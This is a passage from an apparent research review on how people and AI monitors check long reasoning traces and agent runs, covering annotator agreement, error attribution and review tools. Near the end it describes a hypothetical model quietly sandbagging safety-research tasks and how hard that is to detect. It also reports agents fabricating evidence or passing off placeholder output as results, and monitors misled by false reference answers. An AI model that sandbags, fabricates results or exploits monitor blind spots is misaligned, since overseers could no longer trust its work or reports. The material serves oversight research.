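| *REVEAL*, factual steps | 3.4 | 0.49 |
| *REVEAL*, logical steps | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| *BIG-Bench Mistake*, sorting words | 11.7 | 0.979 |
| *BIG-Bench Mistake*, tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 0.998 |
| *BIG-Bench Mistake*, logical deduction | 8.3 | 0.996 |
| *BIG-Bench Mistake*, multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 0.984 |

Length can't explain the gap, because the word-sorting traces are more than three times as long as those in *REVEAL*. The kind of task is a better explanation, since *BIG-Bench Mistake* uses puzzles chosen so that mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. In one trace, the model has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order, and its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", which anyone can spot by counting the words. The final answer still has all four words in the right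 order, so this is another correct answer with a faulty step.

Jacovi and colleagues tried to make the task easier by having annotators judge logic separately from facts. When judging logic, annotators had to assume the stated facts were true. If a model gave the wrong population for Texas and then correctly compared that figure with California's, the comparison counted as sound. Agreement on logical steps was still only 0.46.

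Some of this may be due to the way alpha corrects for chance agreement, which is higher when one label dominates. In the final labels, 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. If individual annotators had used the two labels in the same proportions, an alpha of 0.46 would mean raw agreement of about 88%. But the labels in *BIG-Bench Mistake* were also lopsided, with a mistake in 266 of the 300 word-sorting traces, and alpha there was close to 1.

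Jacovi and colleagues also examined the disputed steps. In 18% of the answers, fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. The researchers published those answers separately instead of discarding them, which let them look for the causes of the disagreement. A step could have more than one cause.

Among the disputed factual steps, 26% required general knowledge or an inference that the Wikipedia passage did not state, and in 24% the disagreement was about what the label categories meant. Others needed specialist knowledge or stated something too firmly. Among the disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% contained an unclear reference, and 29% followed an invalid inference in an earlier step.

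That last cause is inherited errors. One reviewer could accept step 6 of the supplier trace because it follows from step 3, while another could reject it because it is false. Jacovi and colleagues left the correctness of such steps undefined in their scheme, but annotators could still disagree about whether the earlier inference was invalid.

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that people can label errors reliably only when the criteria are objective. Whether a summary includes the important content of a text, for example, is a matter of opinion. They also point out that objective tasks such as word sorting have little in common with what people use AI for. Near-perfect agreement on *BIG-Bench Mistake* is therefore weak evidence of how far reviewers would agree on errors in a legal analysis or a research plan.

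Their solution was to design more realistic tasks with objective criteria, such as writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements. Labelling the responses took a lot of work even though they were short. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent 90 hours labelling 900 responses, which averaged under 170 tokens, or six minutes per response.

Kamoi and colleagues list the correctness of reasoning among their objective criteria because logical validity is well defined. The results from *REVEAL* suggest that this is too optimistic for reasoning in ordinary language. Reviewers can apply the definition of validity once all the premises are stated, but models leave many of them out. Reviewers then have to decide which unstated premises are acceptable, and they disagree.

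Reviewers can disagree even about arithmetic. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged whether steps were relevant, mathematically accurate, consistent with earlier steps and correct overall. Agreement between annotators varied widely on all four questions, although the researchers had clarified the guidelines after a pilot. The researchers suspected that this was because people reason in different ways.

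Better definitions can considerably improve agreement, at least when AI models do the labelling. Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to label factual errors under two definitions. The first counted any claim missing from a short reference answer as an error. The second, which the human annotators used, allowed extra details if they were true. Kappa between the model and the main human annotator was 0.41 under the first definition and 0.71 under the second. Adding a detailed decision procedure to the second definition raised kappa only to 0.74. If people respond in the same way, a team whose reviewers disagree should first check whether they are all using the same definition of an error.

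### Agreement on longer answers

Valjakka and colleagues also found that labels differed more often on longer answers, but the differences were mainly between AI judges and a person. Labels from three of the best AI judges differed from the main human annotator's on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20–23% of answers cut off by the length limit.

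The two human annotators agreed almost as well on long answers as on short ones. Their kappa was 0.83 (95% interval 0.73–0.91) on complete answers and 0.75 (0.61–0.86) on cut-off answers, which were generally longer. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Even the AI judges' decline may not be caused by length. Almost three quarters of the cut-off answers came from a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The human annotators agreed less on that set than on the other two, so answers to those questions may simply be harder to judge.

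All of these answers were also much shorter than reasoning traces. The limit was 96 or 128 tokens, depending on the model, so the longest were about 100 words. A reviewer checking one has no chain of steps to follow and no first error to locate. The finding is therefore a reason to test how agreement changes over thousands of words, but it doesn't show how much agreement would fall.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

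Reviewers can agree and all be wrong. If two people read the supplier trace, accept "10 days" as a fair summary of the deadline and approve the order, they agree perfectly, and no measure of agreement will reveal the mistake.

A shared blind spot can make reviewers look more reliable. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faulty traces. If their misses are independent, two reviewers will give the same verdict on 52% of those traces, and three will all miss about 6%. Now suppose 30% of the traces contain an error that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer independently misses one in seven of the rest, so each still misses 40% overall. Two reviewers now agree 83% of the time, and three all miss 30%. Agreement has risen although no reviewer has become more accurate, and adding a third reviewer barely helps.

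Reviewers can miss the same errors because of their training, their instructions or the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues warn that raters who all apply the wrong definition can agree closely without measuring what the researchers wanted. Yeadon and colleagues note that they could see the reference answers when they made their final labels, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss in traces with correct answers.

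A reference answer can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically unsound. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept. Without those corrections, annotators who trusted the supplied answers could have agreed with each other and still misjudged whether a trace was sound.

Low agreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. If only one step in a trace is the first error and two reviewers name different steps, at most one of them is right. In the physics pilot, pairs of reviewers agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time. Even if both were right every time they agreed, and one was right every time they disagreed, their average accuracy would be 43.4% plus half of the remaining 56.6%, or about 72%. Their real accuracy could be much lower.

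That limit depends on each error having a single correct location. Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error, so two reviewers who chose different steps could both be right. Asking reviewers to give the step number and explain the error in a sentence would help show whether they had found the same mistake.

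## Checking whether a long agent run kept to its task

An agent can buy, book and delete things, so a reviewer has to judge what it did as well as what it wrote. A mistake in a maths solution usually does no harm if the model corrects it ten steps later. If the purchasing assistant places the wrong order at step 7 and notices at step 17, its reasoning has recovered, but the company may still have to pay. *TRAJDEBUG*, which presents a method for diagnosing failed runs, therefore checks for lasting damage as well as for a correction. Irreversible actions count as damage, and so does a correction that comes only after the mistake has used up more than half of the run.

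### Holding the task in mind

An agent's instructions may come from several places. In one of the paper's examples, an agent handles customer service for an airline over 49 steps. The customer wants to move both flights of a return trip back by a day and, if the extra cost is within $200, upgrade to business class. The airline's policy, which the agent receives separately, requires every flight in a booking to be in the same cabin. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the customer asks about upgrading only the outbound one. At step 25, the agent replies that this costs an extra $152 and fits the budget.

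A reviewer who compares step 25 with the customer's request will see a helpful answer. To find the error, they have to remember a rule that was given before the conversation began.

Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* traced 52% of decisive errors in customer-service runs and 73% in coding runs to a conflict with the task's instructions. Nearly all the others conflicted with something earlier in the run, such as a tool result. Fewer than 3% were contradictions within a single step, so reading each step on its own would expose very few decisive errors. These shares are rough because the annotators agreed only modestly on the categories (kappa about 0.4).

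Reviewers also have to judge whether a detour serves the task. Suppose the purchasing assistant stops to look up public holidays. The lookup is useful if the deadline is ten working days, but it looks like drift to a reviewer who remembers only "10 days".

Wasted steps are weak evidence of drift, because successful runs contain them too. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to classify each step taken by coding agents. The tool classified 22% of steps as ineffective in runs that solved the task and 40% in runs that did not.

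Small breaches of instructions are also common. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators labeled 841 errors in 148 agent runs, and 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction. They rated about 44% of these as low-impact.

They also scored each run from 1 to 5 for adherence to the user's instructions, but the same score also covered whether the agent completed the task, and the top score required both. The scale has no obvious place for an agent that finished the job by ignoring a spending limit, or for one that respected every limit but ran out of time.

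### Which step doomed the run

The airline run ended at a human operator's desk, with the customer's upgrade still not done. Several steps along the way were wrong.

| Step | What the agent did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignored the customer's preferred flight times in a search | The next turn still produced a suitable flight |
| 13 | Left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums | Later cost estimates were wrong |
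| 25 | Offered to upgrade only the outbound flight | The agent committed itself to a plan that the policy forbids |
| 27 | Tried to make the change | The system priced both flights as business class, at $725, and the payment failed |
| 33 | Proposed splitting the payment | The booking system does not support this |
| 39 | Retried a gift card that had already failed | The payment failed again |

Reviewers could understand the run perfectly and still choose different steps, depending on what they are asked to find. A reviewer looking for the first error should choose step 9. The human label for the decisive error, the one responsible for the failure, is step 25. A reviewer asked for every contributing step could list 25, 33 and 39, and arguably 13. A reviewer asked when the trouble first became visible would choose step 27.

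*TRAJDEBUG* uses the definition of a decisive error from Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed agent runs. As in *TrajAudit*, a decisive error is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, but the Who&When definition also assumes that the rest of the run then goes correctly.

Taken literally, this test is too broad. Even the harmless search at step 9 would pass, because the airline run succeeds if everything after that step goes correctly. The annotators' guidelines therefore exclude mistakes that the agent later corrected and mistakes that never affected the outcome, so annotators have to judge what effect each mistake had on the rest of the run.

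Human reviewers find long agent runs hard to check. In a pilot study, three computer science students labelled the errors in 50 failed runs. The researchers counted only errors that all three had marked, and still found 381, or nearly eight per run. Of the errors that weren't decisive, agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed uncorrected but never mattered. Agreement between the students, measured by kappa, was 0.54 on whether a step was wrong and only 0.38 on what became of the error.

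Collections of failed runs also differ in what they label. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest decisive error that is still unrepaired when the run ends. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second carries it out, the instruction gets the label. The paper also lists one collection that labels the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and another that separately labels the decisive error, the point of no recovery and the first visible sign.

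The step that looks most wrong is often the result of an earlier mistake. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a Who&When run in which a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant web page, and the agent makes more mistakes while trying to recover. They argue that automated scorers that judge steps independently tend to pick these later steps, which look worse than the click. A person skimming for errors might do the same, though the study did not test people.

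### How far reviewers of long runs agree

The 1,140 runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, with a median of 145. They cover software repair, terminal commands, travel planning, web browsing and services such as deliveries. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled the runs. Each student saw the task, the full history and the automatic verdict that the run had failed, then named the agent responsible and the decisive step.

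Zhang and colleagues had labels from more than one student for 294 runs, which gave them 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. They were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

Two people choosing at random in a 145-step run would pick the same step 0.7% of the time and come within five steps 7% of the time, so the students did far better than chance. But only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed were within five steps, so the disagreements were rarely about which of several nearby steps to choose. Students who blamed the same agent named the same step 59% of the time, compared with 4% for those who blamed different agents, whose choices were typically 42 steps apart.

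In one travel-planning run, an error is both consequential and hard to locate. The traveller has $1,200 for a three-day trip. At step 72, a search returns accommodation prices without saying what period they cover. The agent then records several of them as two-night totals, including $483 for one flat at step 73 and $317 for another at step 74. It eventually chooses the $317 flat.

Prices in this set of tasks are per night, so the flat costs $634. Together with the $596 flights, that puts the trip over budget before meals are counted. A checking agent approves the budget, and a manager agent later corrects a different sum by $100 but doesn't correct the price of the flat.

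The official label is step 73, where the agent first misreads a price, although that price is for the flat it didn't choose. A reviewer who marked step 74 would be counted as disagreeing with the label, despite having found the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who didn't know the pricing rule might find no error, because the rule isn't in the search results.

Limited reading time may explain some of the wider disagreements. The runs average about 182,000 characters, or very roughly 30,000 words, which would take two hours to read at an ordinary pace. The students typically spent 30 to 40 minutes, so they must have read the original text selectively. To help them navigate, they had AI-written summaries of the activity that contained no judgements about errors. Two students who read different parts could easily choose different steps.

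Practice may help labellers agree. On 100 runs that the students labelled first as training, pairs named the same step only 24.7% of the time. Agreement later improved under the same definition, but on different runs, so practice may not account for all of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy by run length for six methods that use an AI model to find the labelled step, but they don't report whether people agreed less on longer runs. The best method found the step in 35% of runs of up to 63 steps and in 19% to 24% of runs in each of the four longer groups, with no steady decline. The next best method's accuracy fell from 28% in the shortest group to 6% in the longest. Because the groups contain different mixes of tasks, length may not be the cause of these differences.

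### Why other studies report higher agreement

Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* agreed much more often, with a kappa for the decisive step of 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.674 on longer coding runs. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for a random 15% of their coding runs, which two people labelled independently. The table's figure of 0.40 for *LongRCA Bench* is based on the assumption that annotators agreeing by chance would choose steps at random.

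| Runs | Average steps | Pairs naming the same step | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRCA Bench*, five kinds of task | 156 | 40.3% | about 0.40 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | 29 | 91.2% | 0.91 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, coding | 120 | 66.7% | 0.674 |
| *CodeTracer*, coding | 20 to 44, depending on the agent | not given | 0.73 |

The figure of 0.674 excludes the hardest cases. Three people labelled each of 110 coding runs, and the researchers kept only the 86 on which at least two chose the same step, so every remaining run has at least one matching pair out of three. Pairwise agreement on these runs was 66.7%, which means that all three people agreed on about half of them, or 43. All three chose different steps in the 24 discarded runs, so pairwise agreement across all 110 falls to about 52%.

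The annotators also saw which steps three AI models had proposed as decisive. If the models proposed three different steps, two annotators who each picked one of them at random would agree a third of the time, however long the run was. The final labels matched one model's proposals in 77% of the customer-service runs. This could be because the model was usually right or because it influenced the annotators, and the figures don't show which.

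Li and colleagues labelled the runs themselves. They had the reference solution, could run the software to check doubtful cases, and saw up to 15 attempts at the same task by different combinations of models and agent software. They therefore knew each task far better than a typical reviewer would.

It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to length, because the customer-service runs, besides being short, have explicit rules and an exact record of what the agent should have changed. Coding runs can fail in ways that leave more room for argument about what went wrong.

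### Working backwards from the failure

Li and colleagues asked annotators to trace each failed run backwards from the failing test. The annotators found the step that had produced the error, then identified the earlier decision that had led to that step. They repeated this until the preceding steps contained no error or the cause lay outside the agent's earlier decisions. They gave the label to the earliest faulty decision in the chain.

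In the airline run, a reviewer could start from the hand-off to a human and work backward. The agent gave up because its payments kept failing, and it kept retrying because it had mistaken the first failure for a payment problem. That failure came from the attempt to put one flight in business class, which came from the offer at step 25. The customer's question just before the offer was reasonable, so the chain stops there. The reviewer would not reach the flawed search at step 9, because nothing in the chain depends on it.

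The method saves reviewers from examining many harmless errors, but they can stop too soon. Yeadon and colleagues suspected that their AI monitors did this when the monitors knew the correct answer to a physics problem. In the airline run, a reviewer who stopped at the rejected payment would blame step 27.

Backward tracing also has to start from a known failure. In the supplier trace, the order arrives on time and no test fails, so someone would first have to discover that a valid order could have cost £960. For coding runs that passed every test, Li and colleagues had annotators mark only redundant steps and attempts that the agent later undid, so they would not have labelled a breach of an instruction that the tests didn't cover.

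Many failures give no obvious signal. Li and colleagues found that agents often fabricated evidence or presented placeholder output as real results on tasks that none of their five models could solve. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service runs in which success depended on the final contents of a database. A successful run could end with the same polite hand-off as one in which the agent had simply stopped. When they asked an AI judge whether each run had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures, so its verdicts were almost useless.

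The agreement figures in the table all come from people who already knew that the run had failed, so the figures measure how well reviewers explain a known failure. The studies do not show how often the same people would notice that an apparently successful run had strayed from its task.

### What a second reading measures

Labelling every error in a run takes much longer than naming one step. Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with software engineering and debugging experience go through each run call by call and record the type, evidence and impact of every error. This took about 30 minutes for a run that answered a research question and 40 minutes for one that fixed software. Four rounds of checking added about 20 minutes each, for totals of roughly 110 and 120 minutes. None of this time was spent checking facts against sources outside the run.

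Checkers changed the labels on 5.3% of the logged calls in 33 of the research runs and on 5.6% in 30 of the software runs. Deshpande and colleagues interpret these low rates as high agreement between annotators. But a checker who starts from someone else's labels is not judging independently. They may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen, and a checker who skimmed the run and changed nothing would produce a revision rate of zero.

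The rates also look low because most calls contain no error; in the software runs, only 19% do. If the reviewed runs were typical, about 84 of their 444 calls contained an error. Checkers changed the labels on 25 calls, which is a lot compared with 84, although the first annotator may have considered some of those 25 calls sound. To measure agreement, a second person would have to label the same runs without seeing the first person's work.

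### How much position alone predicts

If the labelled step usually falls in the same part of a run, a fixed guess can score well regardless of what the run contains. Naagarajan and Streif found that always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their own runs. They recommend comparing every method with the best of three fixed guesses (the first, middle or last step) and crediting the method only for its improvement over that guess.

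Their high figures are weak evidence about human labels, because no person chose the steps. The researchers replayed each run to find the earliest database change that made the goal impossible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent had stopped while the task was still possible, so the researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is at or near the end by definition. On the failures where replay did find a decisive step, the last-step rule was barely better than chance.

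The human labels in *LongRCA Bench* are much less predictable. In three of its five groups of tasks, covering 347 runs, the labelled step is never the last one. In the other two groups, it is among the last 18 steps in 265 runs. Always choosing the last step would therefore be right in at most 23% of the 1,140 runs. On average, the labelled step comes a quarter of the way through the software-repair runs and 60% of the way through the travel-planning runs. Reviewers could use these positions to decide where to look first, but they would still need to read the run.

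The agent that people blame is easier to predict. Always naming the agent that annotators blamed most often in each group would be right about 40% of the time overall and 82% in the group of service tasks. Two students agreed on which agent was responsible in 66% of pairs, but part of that agreement may reflect how often that agent is at fault.

Comparing scores with random guessing matters even more for short runs. The shorter runs in Who&When average 8.7 steps, so choosing a step at random would be right at least 11% of the time. The first methods published for that collection scored 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other.

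### A failure that no single run shows

An agent can also depart from its task without taking any single step that a reviewer could flag. Suppose a model puts less effort into work it has been trained to avoid, without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it might complete 10% of the graded items when the instructions describe the work as safety research and 16% when they describe it as AI capabilities research.

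A reviewer might see the model abandon a working solution or overstate an obstacle, but one such run would prove little, because agents also abandon good ideas and misjudge obstacles when they are trying their best. An open refusal would be much easier to spot.

If each task has 20 graded items, the two completion rates work out to about two and three completed items, so a reviewer who sees two completed items can't tell whether the agent was reluctant or the task was difficult. Even if the items are independent, a researcher would need about 490 of them under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size by the usual statistical standard. That means about 25 tasks, each run under both framings.

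## Tools and procedures that help reviewers

A reviewer can find the mistake in the supplier trace by comparing step 1 with the task's exact wording. The simplest aid is therefore a screen that keeps the task visible while the reviewer reads the trace.

### Keeping the task beside the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested interactive interfaces for explaining AI reasoning in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates to check AI solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, all in the same format, which was one of four. For each solution, the student said whether it was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

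One format was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the same reasoning in separate blocks of text, in lines of simple code, or in a graph with arrows between the quantities. The interactive formats kept the problem and a short summary of it in a panel on the left and the steps on the right, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Named the faulty step | Average time per solution |
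|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Blocks of text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error. Someone who marked all ten wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Localisation is a fairer test, since a student guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

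The paper also prints the same overall test result for accuracy, localisation and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The comparisons between pairs of formats are more useful. In localisation, the evidence that the graph did better than plain text is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence for the code format (p = 0.021) and the blocks of text (p = 0.045) is weaker, and the result for the blocks of text rests on a printed statistic of 300.8, although that statistic can only be a whole number or end in .5. None of the pairwise differences in time was statistically significant.

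The graph itself may not have caused the improvement, because the three interactive formats did not differ significantly in accuracy and all had the side panel and the colours. Lim and colleagues, who varied how a solution was written more than how it was displayed on screen, found that people located errors best in plain text.

Each student judged only one sound solution, which gave about 31 such judgments per format, so the study provides little evidence about whether the displays cause false alarms. The solutions were also short enough for the plain-text group to see the problem and the steps close together. A side panel might help more in a long trace, where the problem would otherwise be several screens away.

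In the supplier example, the panel would put "within 10 working days" next to "within 10 days", giving the reviewer a good chance of noticing that "working" is missing. The summary and colours could hide the error. If a model wrote the summary and shortened the deadline to "10 days", the reviewer would see the same wrong deadline twice. If the display coloured only the number, the matching 10s would make step 1 look right.

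### Mapping which step rests on which

A graph of seven steps is easy to read, but long traces contain many more links, which a person or a tool has to find. ReasonDiag, the tool described in *When the Chain Breaks*, finds these links automatically. Before designing it, the researchers asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to review a faulty trace. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions back to premises, and three complained that the trace was too long or had no summary.

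ReasonDiag first splits a trace into sentences. GPT-5 labels what each sentence does, such as planning or computing, and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, like "Let us consider this approach". For each remaining sentence, GPT-5 identifies the earlier sentences it relies on. The question counts as step 0, so a sentence can rely on the question directly.

The tool checks these sentences in two ways:

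- **Facts.** A program searches the web for evidence about each claim. ReasonDiag flags the claim if the evidence refutes it, if sources conflict, or if the search finds nothing.
- **Logic.** GPT-5 translates a sentence and its premises into formulas, and a logic solver called Z3 tests whether the sentence follows from them. A small leap or an unstated assumption is enough to raise a flag.

The reviewer sees the steps along a line, with red arcs running from each flagged step to the later steps that depend on it. Clicking a flagged step shows its premises or the evidence against it. A second view groups the steps into sections, much as He and colleagues did for their annotators. The original text stays available.

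One user, a doctoral student in machine learning, reviewed a trace in which a model was asked how many times a particular New York Yankees player had batted in the 1977 season. The student followed the links back from the answer and found that the model had first given the player's statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the statistics as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. Someone reading from top to bottom could easily forget the original doubt by the time they reached the answer.

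In the supplier trace, a reviewer could follow four links on the map from step 7 back to the task and find the misread deadline. But the map can miss links. ReasonDiag finds premises using a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, whose models found about 90% of them. If the tool finds each link independently with that probability, the map will include all four links 66% of the time, and all the links in a chain of ten 35% of the time.

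The logic check might also catch the error, because "within 10 days" doesn't follow from "within 10 working days". A delivery that takes 13 calendar days would meet the working-day limit but not the 10-day limit. However, GPT-5 has to translate both phrases, and if it writes each as "delivery time is at most 10", the solver will find that step 1 follows.

The researchers tested the automatic checks on 13 DeltaBench traces, in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, it found fewer faulty sentences (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%).

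Some researchers argue that a tool should find more errors even if it raises more false flags, because a reviewer can dismiss a false flag but would have to search the whole trace for a missed error. That works if the flags narrow the search. In one trace, ReasonDiag found every error, but only 8% of its flags were correct, and it flagged unbroken runs of 18 and 98 steps.

The run of 18 began with a single early step, which stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (sums such as 1 + 2 + 3). This is true. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 15, which is 21 − 6. But the fact-checker had found a similar, non-equivalent claim and treated it as a refutation. ReasonDiag then marked the steps that depended on this one as errors too. Across all 13 traces, 44% of the false flags arose this way, from dependence on an earlier flagged step.

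A reviewer who traces a run of flags back to its source may not have to check each one. If they recognise that the statement about triangular numbers is true, they can dismiss all 18 flags at once, but if they trust the web evidence, they will reject 18 sound steps.

The same thing could happen with the supplier trace. If the suppliers' prices aren't published online, the web search will find nothing, and ReasonDiag will flag step 2. Steps 3 to 7 all depend on step 2, directly or indirectly, so the display could mark six of the seven steps and leave only step 1, the real error, unmarked.

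Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But the study had no comparison group reading plain text, and ratings are weaker evidence than a count of the errors people find. One user said finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Another said when many lines cross, it is impossible to tell which steps they connect.

### Giving reviewers the answer

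Maps and side panels are little help to a reviewer who doesn't understand the problem. Zheng and colleagues gave reference answers even to mathematicians with doctoral-level knowledge. In the supplier case, a reference answer of "£960 from supplier A" would show that the order was wrong. The reviewer could then look for the rejection of A, in step 3, and follow the premise behind it back to step 1.

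A reviewer may check the answer and neglect the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues measured this in the AI monitors that checked their physics traces. In one condition, they told the monitors that the reference answer was known to be correct and warned them that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

This raised the share of wrong-answer traces that the monitors flagged by 30 percentage points compared with having no answer. It did not noticeably help on the 24 traces that had a correct answer but contained an error, where the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3).

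The study's main detection score averages the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed. When given the correct answer, the monitors averaged 80%. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged a trace only when its answer differed from the correct one would have scored 89%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can check an argument.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces the same but changed the reference answers. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they told seven of the monitors that the trace's answer was known to be correct. The rate at which the monitors flagged these traces was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference answer.

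The false answer even made monitors overlook errors they had found without an answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without an answer had identified the exact first error. Monitors passed the trace in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one. Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate monitor without an answer, flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces in that condition and 19% when given the false answer.

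The opposite swap made monitors find errors that weren't there. The researchers took 50 sound traces and told the monitors that a wrong answer, taken from another model's solution, was correct. Flagging rose by 58 points compared with when the monitors had the true answer. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

These experiments tested only AI models, so they can't show how strongly a false reference answer would affect people. The moral-judgement study by Park and colleagues gives some reason for concern. Its participants reported errors in sound explanations more often when the verdict contradicted the usual one, even though they had only their own opinion to judge the verdict by. People might be more easily swayed by an answer they believe comes from an expert.

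A correct reference answer can be hard to get. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians independently answer each of 319 medical exam questions and assess a GPT-4 model's reasoning about it. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but didn't see the official answers. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer.

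The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the official answers were wrong, or whether British and American practice differed, so they left those questions out of their main results. They had also mostly chosen questions where the model disagreed with the official answer, which probably made wrong official answers more common than usual.

In the supplier case, a colleague who also overlooked the word "working" could give "£1,104 from supplier B" as the reference answer. That answer would match the trace, so the reviewer would have less reason to reread the task.

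Reviewers could reduce this risk by reaching a verdict before they see the answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with monitors that judged each trace without the answer, then received the correct answer and could revise their verdicts. The monitors identified the step with the error in 42% of faulty traces, slightly more than the 38% they identified when they had the answer from the start.

Seeing the answer also led monitors to withdraw some correct flags on traces with faulty reasoning but a correct answer. A human reviewer could write down the suspect step and why it seems wrong before looking at the answer, so that a colleague could check any flag the reviewer later withdrew.

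### AI critics

Reviewers who are short of time can have an AI critic read the trace first and list the steps that look suspicious. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown a model's criticisms. Those tasks were simpler than checking a long argument, however. Recchia and colleagues add that most research on AI-assisted oversight has measured whether people reach the right verdict, with much less attention to whether they identify the real problem.

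A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues collected GPT-4's arguments for and against solutions to 648 programming problems. About half of the solutions contained a bug. Programmers then looked for mistakes in the arguments and found problems in 323 of the 648 that reached the right verdict.

That rate is probably much higher than a current model's would be, because GPT-4 is old and the researchers chose bugs that it had failed to spot when asked to check the program. But the problem is general enough that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) included a separate test of it in the later, peer-reviewed version of *FindTheFlaws*. The test consists of arguments that correctly say whether a program works but don't correctly identify its errors.

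For example, a critic might correctly flag the supplier trace as faulty but wrongly place the error in the multiplication in step 5. The reviewer would work out 240 × £4.60, get £1,104 and see that the step is right. They might then dismiss the warning and approve the order.

Critics' false alarm rates also vary greatly. In the physics study, when monitors had no reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of faulty traces and 4% of sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 77% and 18%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of faulty traces but also 92% of sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished between them.

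Even with Fable 5's low rate, about seven in ten flagged traces would be sound if only 2% of all traces were faulty. A reviewer who kept finding nothing wrong might start to dismiss the flags without checking them.

The opposite danger is that reviewers check only what the critic flags. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of faulty traces, a critic catches 70%, and their misses are independent. If the reviewer reads every trace in full and also accepts the critic's correct flags, together they will catch 88%. If the reviewer reads only the flagged traces and confirms nine in ten of the faulty ones, they will catch 63%, only slightly more than the reviewer would alone, and most of the benefit would be time saved.

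The two may also miss the same errors, since the critic could just as easily accept "10 days" as a fair summary of the deadline.

Warning reviewers about a model's mistakes may make them less trusting, although the evidence is mixed. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* assessed the first 149 questions without being told how often the model was wrong. For the remaining 170, the researchers told them the model got only 20% right.

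After the warning, the clinician who had answered every question agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%. Nine other clinicians, who had divided the questions among themselves, agreed with the model 54% of the time both before and after. The questions also differed before and after the warning, so the warning may not explain the first clinician's change.

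### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check individual steps in place of a human reviewer. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The program checks late steps as strictly as early ones, however long the proof is.

AI models can now write such proofs. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) describes one tool, AxiomProver. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, a model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate program checks each step. Mathematicians then write an explanation for human readers.

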